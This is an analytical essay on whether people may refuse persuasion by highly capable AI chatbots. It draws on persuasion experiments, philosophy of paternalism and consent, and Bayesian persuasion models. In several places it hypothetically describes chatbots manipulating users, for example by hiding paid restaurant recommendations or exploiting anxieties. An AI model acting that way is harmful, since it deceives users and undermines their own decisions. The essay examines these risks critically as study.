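# A right to decline persuasion by highly capable AI

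## What it would mean to decline persuasion by AI

A right to decline persuasion by AI would let a person refuse to have AI systems contact, advise or argue with them, and would require someone else to respect that refusal. People already turn away canvassers, salespeople and preachers. Now the persuader may be a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns to write from very large collections of text). These chatbots can discuss almost any subject with millions of people at once, and they have become good at changing minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that chatbots moved opinions further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

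To decline persuasion by AI is to state a decision that others have to respect, which goes further than closing a chat window, as anyone can do. A refusal therefore needs an addressee and a reasonably clear account of what the addressee must stop doing.

### Persuasion, manipulation, advice and engagement

Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes or does by giving reasons or information. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning. The persuader is the party trying to change someone's mind, and the listener is that person, even if they communicate in writing.

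El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, draw the line in much the same place. They describe rational persuasion as trying to change a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation has the same aim but exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. They call both "persuasion", though the narrower sense of the word covers only the rational kind. In their view, the process of manipulation is itself harmful, even if the outcome is good. The process of rational persuasion is not, but its outcome can still be harmful. For example, a system might use good reasons to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet, and the person might then develop an eating disorder.

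Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, emphasize concealment instead. In their account, persuaders offer reasons that the other person can think about and evaluate, while manipulators influence people in ways those people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The two accounts mostly agree, but they differ on cases such as an open guilt trip. El-Sayed and colleagues list stirring up negative emotions as a manipulative strategy, whereas Susser and colleagues consider a guilt trip that the target sees through a failed attempt at manipulation.

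Persuasion and manipulation are harder to separate in real conversations than in definitions. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and they give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. The coach is both persuading and manipulating, perhaps within one sentence, so a client's request to stop the manipulation but continue the persuasion would be fairly hard to follow.

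A persuader can also manipulate while saying only true things. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna arguing with Bob about abortion. Anna keeps quiet about some facts about fetal development because she thinks Bob would wrongly count them against her position. Everything she tells him is accurate, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and thinks it usually wrongs Bob, but only if he had no compelling reason to expect a one-sided argument. Jurors know that lawyers leave things out, and customers know that salespeople do too. On this account, the same selective answer could be acceptable from a candidate's chatbot but manipulative from an assistant that people believe is neutral.

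It also isn't obvious what a chatbot intends, though most definitions of manipulation require intention and the word "attempt" suggests it. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, drop the requirement and count as persuasion any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. That seems too broad for a right of refusal, since it would include a weather forecast. A more workable test might be based on what the people running the system set it up to do, and on whether its text contains an argument for something.

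An adviser helps someone make a decision but leaves the decision to them. The philosopher B. J. Diggs, whom Breakey quotes, thought that a persuader has in effect already made the other person's decision and is trying to get them to accept it. An assistant that compares two pension plans at a user's request is advising her, but it is persuading her if it keeps pressing for one of them after she has said she'd like to think it over.

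Engagement means keeping someone in contact with a system, whether or not their opinions change. Designers can measure it directly. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot created by Microsoft, which its designers optimised for the number of conversational turns per session. It reached 23, compared with an average of nine for text conversations between humans. Engagement does not change anyone's mind by itself, but it gives a persuader time and familiarity to work with.

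### A voter with two chatbots

Suppose a voter in the United States gets a short text from a candidate before the November 2026 midterm elections, and the text ends in a question. A human almost certainly wrote and sent it. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, AI usually takes over only when the recipient answers. If she answers, she will then be talking to a chatbot. One vendor, Convos, says its chatbot replies within 30 seconds in any language. The chatbot also collects what she says she wants from her representatives, and the campaign can use that to shape later messages.

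One such campaign is that of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that his team used chatbots to text voters, though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI". Few recipients write back, so the voter who answers is already unusual. Another vendor told NPR that about 5–10% reply, and *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign where 1.7% did.

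She also has a free account with ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, which she uses for recipes, work emails and occasional questions about politics. OpenAI began testing ads there on February 9, 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The ads are labelled and appear below the answers. OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, states that ads do not influence the answers, that the company does not optimise for time spent, and that it currently allows no political advertising. OpenAI chooses ads by the topic of the conversation and, if she leaves personalisation on, by her past chats and the assistant's memory of her. If she turns personalisation off, she will still see ads. She can remove them without paying, but then she gets fewer messages and loses tools such as image generation. Some ads let her start a conversation with the advertiser.

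The campaign's chatbot contacted the voter uninvited and is plainly meant to win her vote. She sought out the assistant herself, and OpenAI says that ads appear beside its answers and do not influence them.

### Four things she might refuse

The simplest way to decline persuasion by AI is to refuse all messages from an AI. This refusal is also the easiest to check, since the recipient can see whether a text has arrived. The wording still matters, because if a human sends the first text and software handles the rest, a ban on AI contact would allow that first text and apply only after the recipient had replied.

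She might instead keep both channels open but refuse persuasion on a particular topic. For example, she might let the assistant explain how to register to vote but not want it to make a case about abortion or immigration. This is hard to apply because information on a contested subject can shift opinions, as argument can. The assistant couldn't answer plain factual questions on the topic under a strict reading of her refusal, but under a loose one it could still argue by choosing which facts to mention.

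Or she might accept the argument but refuse the tailoring, the use of personal data to fit the argument to her. That data often comes from profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict a person's traits or choices. El-Sayed and colleagues see little wrong with personalisation itself. Someone with a history of burnout, for instance, has particular reasons to take a break, and it makes sense to mention them. They worry that personalisation makes manipulation more effective, as when a system uses scare tactics on someone prone to anxiety. The philosopher Thomas Mitchell goes further, arguing that choosing who sees which arguments can mislead an audience even if every argument is rational. For example, a voter who hears only about jobs may never learn what the candidate tells her neighbours about hospitals.

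Influence she does not know about differs from the other cases because she can't turn down a particular attempt that she hasn't noticed. She can only refuse such attempts in general and in advance, and then rely on other people to disclose what they are doing. Burtell and Woodside imagine a companion chatbot that, when a user asks what to have for dinner, names a restaurant that has paid for the mention. The user might well have accepted an open advertisement, but she never got the chance to treat the suggestion as one. Much of this hidden influence is already manipulation under either definition above, so a right to refuse it adds less than it seems to. The other refusals are more ambitious because they would also apply to an entirely honest persuader.

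### How strong a protection, and against whom

An opt-out permits influence until the person objects, while an opt-in bars it until they agree. The two differ in how they treat people who do nothing, which is most people most of the time. ChatGPT's ads-free setting is an opt-out that requires users to give something up. Asking users up front can come closer to an opt-in, provided that silence counts as a no. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes an upfront prompt where people can decline personalised ads. If they decline, ads are selected using the current topic and a few details such as general location.

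An outright ban applies whatever the listener wants. The European Union's proposed wording of 2023, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, would prohibit AI systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, with no exception for people who don't mind. A ban seems reasonable for manipulation, and it may be the only thing that helps against influence nobody notices. It seems much less reasonable for honest persuasion, which many people want. They sign up with coaches and weight-loss programmes so that someone will persuade them to do things.

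A right to decline must also be held against someone. The voter could hold hers against the campaign, which has her number and decides whether to text her. But her refusal might not bind the next campaign that hires the same vendor. One vendor, Convos, had roughly half of the more than 100 campaigns it was aiming for in 2026 by July of that year. She could instead hold the right against the developer of the underlying model, who might build the refusal in for every customer at once but may not know who she is. Developers also matter because, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, they could tilt contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equally good AI.

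The state might itself be the persuader, for example by running a chatbot that promotes vaccination or a tax reform. It would also have to make campaigns and companies comply. Asking the government to protect a person from other people's speech is different from asking it to leave her alone.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Experiments usually report a percentage-point shift, the average change in listeners' answers on a 0 to 100 agreement scale compared with a control group. Suppose listeners start at an average of 40. Those who talk to a persuader finish at 48, and the control group finishes at 42. The shift is 6 points rather than 8 because the control group's answers rose by 2 points without any persuasion.

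In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, listeners rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on three items, which the researchers averaged into a score. A program then randomly assigned each listener to a text conversation with a human persuader, a persuasive AI, or, in the control group, ChatGPT on a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations typically took 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the same items again. The researchers compared the groups' later scores, adjusting for each listener's starting score, the policy, and how many of these conversations the listener had already had. Ordinary people recruited online shifted listeners' scores by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 6.1). The AI systems shifted them by 8.2 points more, or about 13 points in total.

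The 4.7-point shift is an average, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. Everyone might have moved a little, or one listener in ten might have moved by 47 points while the others stayed put. Of those who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The team measured the shift just after the chat, and most of it had gone when they contacted listeners again five to ten months later. The scale also doesn't distinguish people who met a good argument from people who fell for a bad one.

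### Honest persuasion by a much better arguer

Hardly anyone defends manipulation, so a right to refuse it is not very controversial, even if it is hard to enforce. The difficult question is whether a large gap in ability between an AI and the people it tries to persuade also gives them a reason to refuse honest persuasion.

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to do something that isn't in the child's interest. The adult in this comparison is both far more capable than the child and acting with a bad purpose. Without the bad purpose, the adult would be something like a teacher, and few people think that a teacher wrongs a pupil by explaining things well. But a voter is not in a pupil's position, since her politics are hers to work out.

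The gap may matter because influence ought to be easy to resist. *Rational Persuasion, Effort and 'Easy Resistibility'* argues that this idea has trouble with standard cases of rational persuasion, at least if "easy" means "without much effort". A sound proof is very hard to resist, but that doesn't make it wrong to show it to someone.

A better argument for the gap starts from the definition of persuasion as giving reasons that a listener can evaluate. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Each claim may be a good reason, but a voter may not be able to weigh 37 of them in a quarter of an hour, and if she can't, she is partly trusting the system. That would be less worrying if true positions were much easier to argue for than false ones. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are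 Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that being right helped human persuaders more than it helped AI, and suggests that the advantage AI gets from being right may shrink further as the systems improve.

If the gap in ability between the campaign's chatbot and the voter gives her no further claim, she needs only good rules against manipulation and her ordinary freedom to stop reading. If it does, she has a claim against the chatbot even when every text it sends her is true, complete and openly signed.

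## Moral arguments about persuading people who do not want it

Philosophers usually treat giving reasons as the respectful way to change someone's mind because an argument, unlike a threat or a trick, leaves the person free to examine and reject it. *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article about doctors and patients, describes the common view that rational persuasion isn't paternalistic because it appeals to a person's own reasoning. Paternalism here means, roughly, putting your own judgment in place of a competent adult's because you think you know better. Cholbi (2016) points out that some of John Stuart Mill's remarks similarly rule out compulsion and control as ways of getting people to act well, but allow reasoning, persuading and even entreating.

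If the common view is right, a refusal matters little morally when the persuader is honest. The voter may stop reading, but the campaign would not wrong her by sending another good argument tomorrow. Several philosophers think the common view is wrong. Most of them had human persuaders in mind, so it helps to test their arguments on a single case involving AI. Suppose the voter has asked the campaign's chatbot to stop trying to persuade her. Everything it writes is accurate and leaves out nothing relevant, the people running it want what is best for her, and it argues far better than she can.

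### When giving reasons shows distrust

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when three conditions hold together. The persuader is motivated by doubt that the listener can gather and weigh the evidence well enough for her own good. The persuader conveys that distrust, openly or by implication. The persuader also intrudes on her deliberation, so that she can't engage with the reasons independently, which she must do for the decision to be fully hers.

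In Tsai's main case, Claire has offers from law schools and from PhD programmes in philosophy. Her father Peter thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake and isn't open to changing his mind. Claire has another month to decide, but that same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data, labour-market forecasts and testimonials about how each profession treats women. Tsai thinks Peter treats her paternalistically even though he makes no secret of what he wants. By stepping in so soon, he conveys that he doesn't expect her to find and weigh the evidence herself, and he takes away her chance to work the question out on her own first.

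Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, replies that distrust, its expression and intrusion all come in degrees. Any attempt to persuade involves a little distrust, since there is no point in offering reasons to someone who has already weighed everything correctly. Suppose Peter thinks only that Claire has missed one useful article. He mentions it, says the choice is hers, and listens to her case for philosophy. He still distrusts her slightly and intrudes, but few people would object. Galley therefore attributes the fault in the original case to how Peter tried to persuade Claire. Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, also argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. Bondy adds that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, the paternalism is epistemic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for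 the good of her beliefs.

These replies seem right about Peter. But they are defenses of an ideal kind of persuasion, and people who refuse persuasion are mostly refusing something that falls short of it. Few people look for a way to avoid a persuader who waits for a good moment, raises one point and then listens.

Tsai's argument is harder to apply to the campaign's chatbot, because distrust is a motive and a chatbot may not have any. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, looks instead to the intentions of the people who deploy it. The argument could then apply to a health department that runs a vaccination chatbot because its officials doubt that the public can read the evidence. It applies less easily to a campaign whose staff may have no opinion of the voter's reasoning and simply want her vote. Tsai offers the three conditions as jointly sufficient, so if the motive is missing, the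 argument can't establish a wrong, but it doesn't rule one out either.

The distrust need not concern the person's own welfare. Galley draws on an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in which a man is asking a question at a talk and an excited colleague takes it over because she thinks she can put it better. She may well be right, and she isn't trying to do him any good, but the question was his to ask. People who deploy a very able AI because they think voters reason badly about politics would be in much the same position as the colleague, even if they had no interest in the voters' own good.

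Intrusion doesn't depend on a motive, and a better arguer probably intrudes more. Claire could at least find gaps in Peter's tables. If an AI has already anticipated everything she might have thought of, she can do little except agree or hunt for a flaw. How much this matters depends on the subject. Hardly anyone wants to work out a bus timetable on their own, but many people want to decide that way what sort of life to lead.

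### Deferring to a better arguer

People may also take an able persuader's word. The philosopher Terry Price argues that even rational persuasion can stop people from thinking for themselves if it gets them to defer. Galley thinks Price blames the wrong thing, and gives the example of Agnes, who wants her daughter Olivia to give up animal products. In one version, Agnes gives Olivia a lot of scientific evidence that she doubts Olivia will understand, hoping it will convince her anyway. Galley doesn't count this as persuasion, because a persuader expects the listener to see why the reasons support the conclusion. In the other version, Agnes wants Olivia to understand but refuses to hear any counter-arguments. Galley counts this as persuasion, but with an "authoritative air", because Agnes treats Olivia as able to receive reasons but not to give any worth hearing.

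The campaign's chatbot could resemble Agnes in both stories. Its operators can't reasonably expect an ordinary listener to weigh dozens of claims in one chat. The listener may end up with what Galley, following Sarah McGrath, calls opaque evidence, which suggests that something is true without explaining why. A student has opaque evidence for a theorem if she believes it only because the exam asks her to prove it. Galley sees no harm in relying on such evidence about plants or the way to the main road, but relying on it is worse for beliefs that shape who someone is, such as moral ones. Galley would not blame a persuader for deference that nobody intended, but operators who know that most of their listeners can't keep up have a weaker excuse.

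The authoritative air is harder to detect in a chatbot because it can answer every objection patiently and at length. But the campaign has already decided what it will argue for, and nothing the voter says can change that. Her objections can at most help the campaign write its next message. This fault comes from the exchange being one-way, so it would remain even if everyone involved meant well. An assistant that could actually concede the point would avoid it.

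### Acting against the listener's will

Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving reasons can be objectionable but disagrees about what is mainly wrong with it when it is. Davis reads Tsai as saying that it undermines the value of the listener's life, but thinks it is wrong mainly because it goes against the listener's will.

The simplest basis for a right to decline is that it is wrong to keep trying to persuade someone who has refused. If a voter says she doesn't want to be argued with and a chatbot keeps arguing, this is wrong even if its claims are accurate and its operators mean well. The objection doesn't depend on whether the chatbot has intentions or what its operators think of her.

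But the same reasoning applies when her brother-in-law tries to persuade her at dinner. If the wrong lies in acting against her will, it is no greater when the persuader is an AI or is good at arguing. The principle also needs limits, because a stranger does nothing wrong by telling a driver that his brake lights are out, even if the driver doesn't want to hear it. A refusal seems to have the most force when it protects something that is hers to control, such as her phone, her evening, or when she makes up her mind. It seems to have less force against a candidate who publishes a leaflet she would rather not exist, because publishing it doesn't interfere with any of these.

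Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, add that a persuader can lack the standing to persuade. They imagine Bertha, who has just found out that she is pregnant, and Alice, an acquaintance with strong views and good arguments about what Bertha should do. A close friend might properly raise those arguments, but it is not Alice's place to do so, however good they are. Candidates are in a better position than Alice, since asking strangers for votes is part of running for office. A campaign therefore has a decent case for sending its first message, but a fifth message, sent after the voter has said no, is much harder to defend.

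### Insensitive, uncivil or manipulative

Marshall's argument in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* doesn't depend on anyone having refused persuasion. It starts from the claims that people often keep their political beliefs largely for personal reasons unrelated to whether the beliefs are true, and that they take pride in these beliefs as evidence that they reason well. Marshall illustrates the first claim with an example from the legal scholar Dan Kahan, in which one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she could lose her friends if she holds the wrong one. Marshall accepts that the psychology behind both claims is uncertain and doesn't say what share of political beliefs they fit.

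A persuader who wants to change such a belief can do one of three things about the personal reasons.

- Ignoring them is insensitive, because it interferes with something the listener is doing for a legitimate purpose, such as keeping her place in a community.
- Mentioning them openly is uncivil. Few people would enjoy hearing that they worry about climate change mainly to stay close to their intellectual friends.
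- Working around them quietly is manipulative.

Marshall illustrates the manipulative option with a canvassing method that the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied. Canvassers ask voters to recall a time when others judged them for being different, and then to connect it with what transgender people go through. The conversations last about ten minutes and can shift opinions by several percentage points for months. The canvassers listen without judging, which makes them seem open-minded, though their goal is to change the voter's attitude. They also don't disclose that they have trained in a technique designed to lower the voter's defences. Marshall thinks that the method may be justified because it protects vulnerable people, but that it still gives the voter some reason to resent it.

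The campaign's chatbot could be insensitive without having any motive, since ignoring what the belief does for her is enough. A capable AI might notice what the belief does for her sooner than most canvassers would. However well it argues, it would then have to either say what it noticed, which is uncivil, or quietly write around it, as a skilled manipulator does. If the chatbot is as honest as the case supposes, it can't take the second option, at least on Marshall's understanding of manipulation.

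Marshall allows that close friends can sometimes point out each other's illusions without being uncivil, because they have helped each other before and each has been wrong at times. A campaign's chatbot has no such history with a voter. A companion chatbot could convincingly fake one, and Marshall warns that faking this kind of relationship is a tempting way to manipulate people.

The argument covers fewer cases than the title suggests. Arguing with the voter about how the county collects its rubbish, for example, does not disrespect her if she has no personal stake in it. The argument also applies to human canvassers, and Marshall, who favours persuasion in general, describes only a presumption that other considerations can defeat.

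### What consent can and cannot cover

Marshall distinguishes between reasons that outweigh disrespect and reasons that remove it. Someone who lies to prevent a disaster may be justified and still owe an apology. Informed, rational consent, however, can remove the disrespect completely. If two people with the same training in persuasion both agree, with full understanding, to use every technique on each other, neither disrespects the other.

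Informed consent to persuasion is difficult to get. Marshall imagines a man sitting at a booth with a sign that calls the moon landing a hoax and invites passers-by to change his mind. He has plainly agreed to an argument. A skilled persuader then dismantles his whole worldview, ignoring signs that this is devastating him. The persuader may still have been insensitive, because the man didn't know how much he stood to lose.

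The gap in ability matters most here. The man at the booth agreed to argue with ordinary passers-by, whom he has probably argued with before and mostly held off. Similarly, a voter who ticks a box to receive "messages from the campaign" has hardly agreed to debate an expert that never tires. For her consent to be meaningful, she would need to know roughly how often people in her position change their minds and how the system persuades them. Some methods would stop working if they were disclosed. Breakey argues that a persuader who deliberately hides relevant evidence fails a "sunlight test" for persuasion, because hiding evidence works only if the listener doesn't know about it.

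Breakey also says we should influence people with their consent, or at least in ways we expect they would consent to. The campaign can assume the voter would consent, since most people don't mind a text, but only until the voter refuses. This principle is a good reason to honour refusals, but a weaker reason to require an opt-in, because the campaign's assumption may well be correct for someone who has said nothing.

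### Influence that nobody abuses

Another objection concerns what the persuader could do. Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition of political thought argue that freedom requires more than the absence of interference. In their view, a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never gives an unwelcome order, because the slave depends on the master's goodwill, a condition they call domination. Someone within reach of a vastly superior persuader might be in a similar position, because even if its operators only ever send her true and useful arguments, they could do otherwise whenever they liked.

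The obvious reply is that a persuader can only offer reasons, which the listener can reject, whereas a master can punish a slave who disobeys. Living within reach of better arguments might be no more like slavery than living near a good library.

A listener often can't tell honest persuasion from manipulation, particularly when the other side argues far better than she does, so the moral difference between them doesn't settle whether she may decline to listen. If a chatbot's operators changed its instructions overnight, it could write just as fluently the next morning and appear just as concerned for her. By staying open to its good arguments, she therefore also leaves herself open to whatever the operators decide next.

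How serious this is depends on how much power the persuader has. The shifts in the Hackenburg experiments were large for a short chat, but they mostly faded and fell far short of mastery. The comparison to mastery fits better when someone has consulted the same assistant every day for years and no longer checks what it tells her.

McKenna applies the idea of domination to society as a whole, and worries that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss public questions. McKenna relied on earlier studies in which AI was about as persuasive as humans, and doubted that it would ever do much better. Newer experiments are evidence against that view, but the worry doesn't depend on how persuasive AI is compared with humans, because whoever can afford to build these systems can spread their arguments very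 widely at little extra cost.

A personal refusal does little about this. A voter can refuse to talk to a chatbot and still hear its arguments from her neighbours, who got them from the same few companies. Disclosure rules or competition between developers would probably do more. Her refusal does make her less dependent on the operators' goodwill, since she can leave when she likes.

### The case for listening

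Mill is also the best-known source of arguments against refusing. In *On Liberty* (1859) he wrote that someone who knows only his own side of a case knows little even of that side. He argued that an unwelcome opinion may be true, or partly true, and that people lose their grasp of even a true belief if nobody challenges it. A very capable AI could be the best opponent the voter ever meets, so by refusing to hear it she seems to deprive herself of the kind of challenge Mill feared censors would suppress.

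Mill was mainly attacking attempts to silence people, however, and her refusal silences nobody, since the campaign can still publish what it likes and anyone else can read it. Mill also thought that people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them and defend them in earnest. A chatbot that would argue the other side for the next client doesn't obviously qualify. This point has limits, because Mill cared about earnestness partly because it makes a case as strong as it can be, and AI can now make a very strong case without it. Mill gives her a good reason to seek out opponents, but it doesn't follow that they may choose when she hears them.

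Galley objects on different grounds, arguing that trying to persuade people is an important way of recognising them as rational agents, and that holding back can be an insult. In one example, David, a professor on his way to give a lecture about vaccine misinformation, stops at a diner and learns that his waitress, Rebecca, is pregnant and plans to decline all vaccines for her child. He has the evidence to argue with her, but he decides that she is incapable of reasoning about the subject and says nothing. According to Galley, David's silence is paternalistic because he substitutes his judgment of her abilities for her own. Galley thinks he should assume that she has made an error and could see it.

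This is a serious objection to some proposals for shielding the public from persuasive AI. Banning honest AI persuasion because voters supposedly can't cope with it would treat all of them as David treats Rebecca. Allowing it only for voters who opt in, for the same reason, would come fairly close. But a campaign that stops because a voter asked it to is acting on her judgment. Galley accepts that David may properly keep quiet for other reasons, such as Rebecca having six tables to serve, and a direct request is surely at least as good a reason.

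Someone who asks not to be persuaded might be wrong to ask. Rini (2018), in *Abortion, Ultrasound, and Moral Persuasion*, argues that people have a moral obligation to be open to sincere moral persuasion, because this openness lets them respect one another's agency. Rini concludes that, in at least some cases, a woman seeking an abortion ought to look at ultrasound images of the fetus. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, whom Marshall quotes, similarly claim that mutual respect in a democracy requires citizens to engage with people they disagree with.

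Distrust of the persuader doesn't automatically cancel the duty either. Galley imagines Kiera, a lawyer whose colleague Luke spread rumours about her and tampered with her work to win a promotion. She has good reason to doubt his apology and doesn't have to accept it. Galley thinks she may still have to engage with the apology if Luke offers evidence that he means it. By the same reasoning, the voter can't excuse herself from listening to a candidate merely by saying that politicians lie.

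Rini opposes laws that force women to view the images, because such laws are incompatible with the respect for agency that supports the obligation. A duty to listen can therefore coexist with a right to refuse. The voter could have that right and sometimes use it badly, as people do with the right to vote. The duty also has limits. Davis and Finlayson, in *When Should we be Open to Persuasion?* (2021), point out that open-mindedness about morally objectionable claims carries moral as well as epistemic risks.

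It is also doubtful that anyone owes a chatbot this openness. Rini grounds it in reciprocal respect, and the campaign's chatbot can't change its position however good the voter's reasons are. The candidate is a fellow citizen who perhaps could. The voter can hear the candidate out by reading a leaflet, going to a meeting or talking to a volunteer. However, a campaign with little money and few volunteers may have no other way to hold a conversation with her, in which case a general refusal of AI would favour its richer rivals.

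Finally, anyone who refuses persuasion will miss some truths. In experiments, chatbots have talked people out of false beliefs, and people who are badly wrong usually don't know they need correcting. Whether or not it can be rational to turn down evidence, it matters morally who is harmed by the refusal. If Claire won't hear the case for law school, most of the harm falls on her, and liberal societies generally let adults make that kind of mistake. But Rebecca's child may be harmed if Rebecca won't hear the case for vaccines.

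That difference is a reason to limit what a refusal covers. Rebecca's refusal of AI persuasion shouldn't stop her doctor from raising the subject or block safety warnings to her phone. She would also lose less if she could lift the refusal at any time, either for one question or permanently.

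## When refusing to hear an argument is rational

Refusing to hear an argument seems to throw information away. A well-known result in decision theory implies that throwing information away is never worthwhile, given some assumptions about the listener and the information. Much of the case for refusing AI persuasion depends on whether those assumptions still hold when a persuader chooses what the listener sees.

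### Why free evidence should not hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, roughly, a person who reasons correctly can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before she decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's proof and describes several forerunners, including a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

Suppose the trip is worth 10 to him in fine weather and −10 in rain, and staying at home is worth nothing. If the chance of fine weather is 60%, going has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so he goes. A free, perfectly accurate forecast would raise the expected value to 6, because he would stay at home whenever it was going to rain. A worthless forecast would leave it at 2, because he would ignore it.

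In general, let A₁, A₂ and so on be the acts a person can choose from, and let E₁, E₂ and so on be the pieces of evidence she might see. EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) is the expected utility of an act once she has seen a given piece of evidence, meaning how good its results would be on average, by her own standards. Good's theorem is then:

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

The left side is the value of looking first and then picking the best act for each piece of evidence. The right side is the value of choosing one act now for every case. After looking, she could still choose the act she would have chosen now, so the left side can't be smaller. It is larger if no single act is best in every case.

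Good's theorem applies only when the evidence is free, and a 14-minute conversation with a chatbot takes up a busy voter's time. If she refuses because she has better things to do, she needs no further defence. The theorem also assumes that looking at the evidence doesn't affect the outcome in other ways and that she revises her beliefs by the rules of probability. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions.

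The theorem also measures value by the person's own probabilities, including her estimate of how likely she is to see each piece of evidence if a given claim is true. She can estimate this from past forecasts when the evidence is a weather forecast, but when it comes from a persuader, that likelihood depends on what the persuader has decided to show her.

### A prosecutor who designs the investigation

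*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a case where the listener knows exactly how the persuader chose the evidence. A judge and a prosecutor both initially believe there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can't lie, because the law makes him report the full result of his investigation, but he decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses.

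Without any investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. When the judge hears "guilty", the probability of guilt is 30/60 = 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

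The judge is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones whom the investigation cleared, which is 70% of the total. If she had refused to listen and acquitted everyone, she would also have been right about 70%, the innocent defendants. Good's theorem holds, since listening has not made her less accurate, but only the prosecutor has benefited. Listening has also put 30 innocent people in prison, which the judge in this example counts as no worse than letting 30 guilty people go free.

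If she were more cautious and convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9, the prosecutor would choose an investigation that implicated about 5% of innocent defendants, and she would convict a third of all defendants. Far fewer innocent people would be convicted, but by her own stricter standard she would again do no better than by acquitting everyone.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader benefits in this way whenever the listener wouldn't already do what he wants and a small change in her beliefs wouldn't change what she does. A voter who moderately prefers the other candidate meets both conditions. Bad news about the campaign's candidate doesn't hurt the campaign, because she wasn't going to vote for him anyway, and good news might win her over, so the campaign has a reason to talk to her. If she understands perfectly how it picks its material, she may have no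 particular reason either to listen or to refuse.

### A judge who trusts too much

Now suppose the judge is wrong about the investigation because the prosecutor has changed his methods. He still implicates all of the guilty defendants, and he implicates a share f of the innocent ones. She still convicts whenever she hears "guilty". Her accuracy is then 0.3 + 0.7(1 − f), which is above the 0.7 she gets by refusing only if f is below 3/7.

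| Share of innocent defendants implicated (f) | Accuracy if she trusts every result | Accuracy if she knows f | Accuracy if she refuses to listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 3/7 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5/7 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 70% |

If f is 1, the investigation implicates everyone, so she convicts everyone and is right only about the 30% who are guilty. A judge who knew f would never do worse than 70%, because she would disregard the results and acquit everyone once f rose above 3/7. So the prosecutor's bias harms the judge only because she is mistaken about how he selects evidence. Listening looked worthwhile by her own mistaken probabilities, as Good's theorem implies it should.

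Being unsure about the prosecutor doesn't hurt her either, as long as she acknowledges her uncertainty. If she thinks he is equally likely to implicate none of the innocent or all of them, hearing "guilty" raises the probability of guilt only to about 46%, and she acquits.

People are more likely to trust a convincing argument too much when it comes from a more capable persuader. They learn how far to trust such arguments mainly by dealing with other people, who often run out of good arguments for false positions. An AI that seldom runs out would make convincing arguments for false positions more common, but listeners might go on trusting convincing arguments as much as before. Some experimental evidence also suggests that listeners can't tell an AI's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones, which would make it hard for them to adjust their trust.

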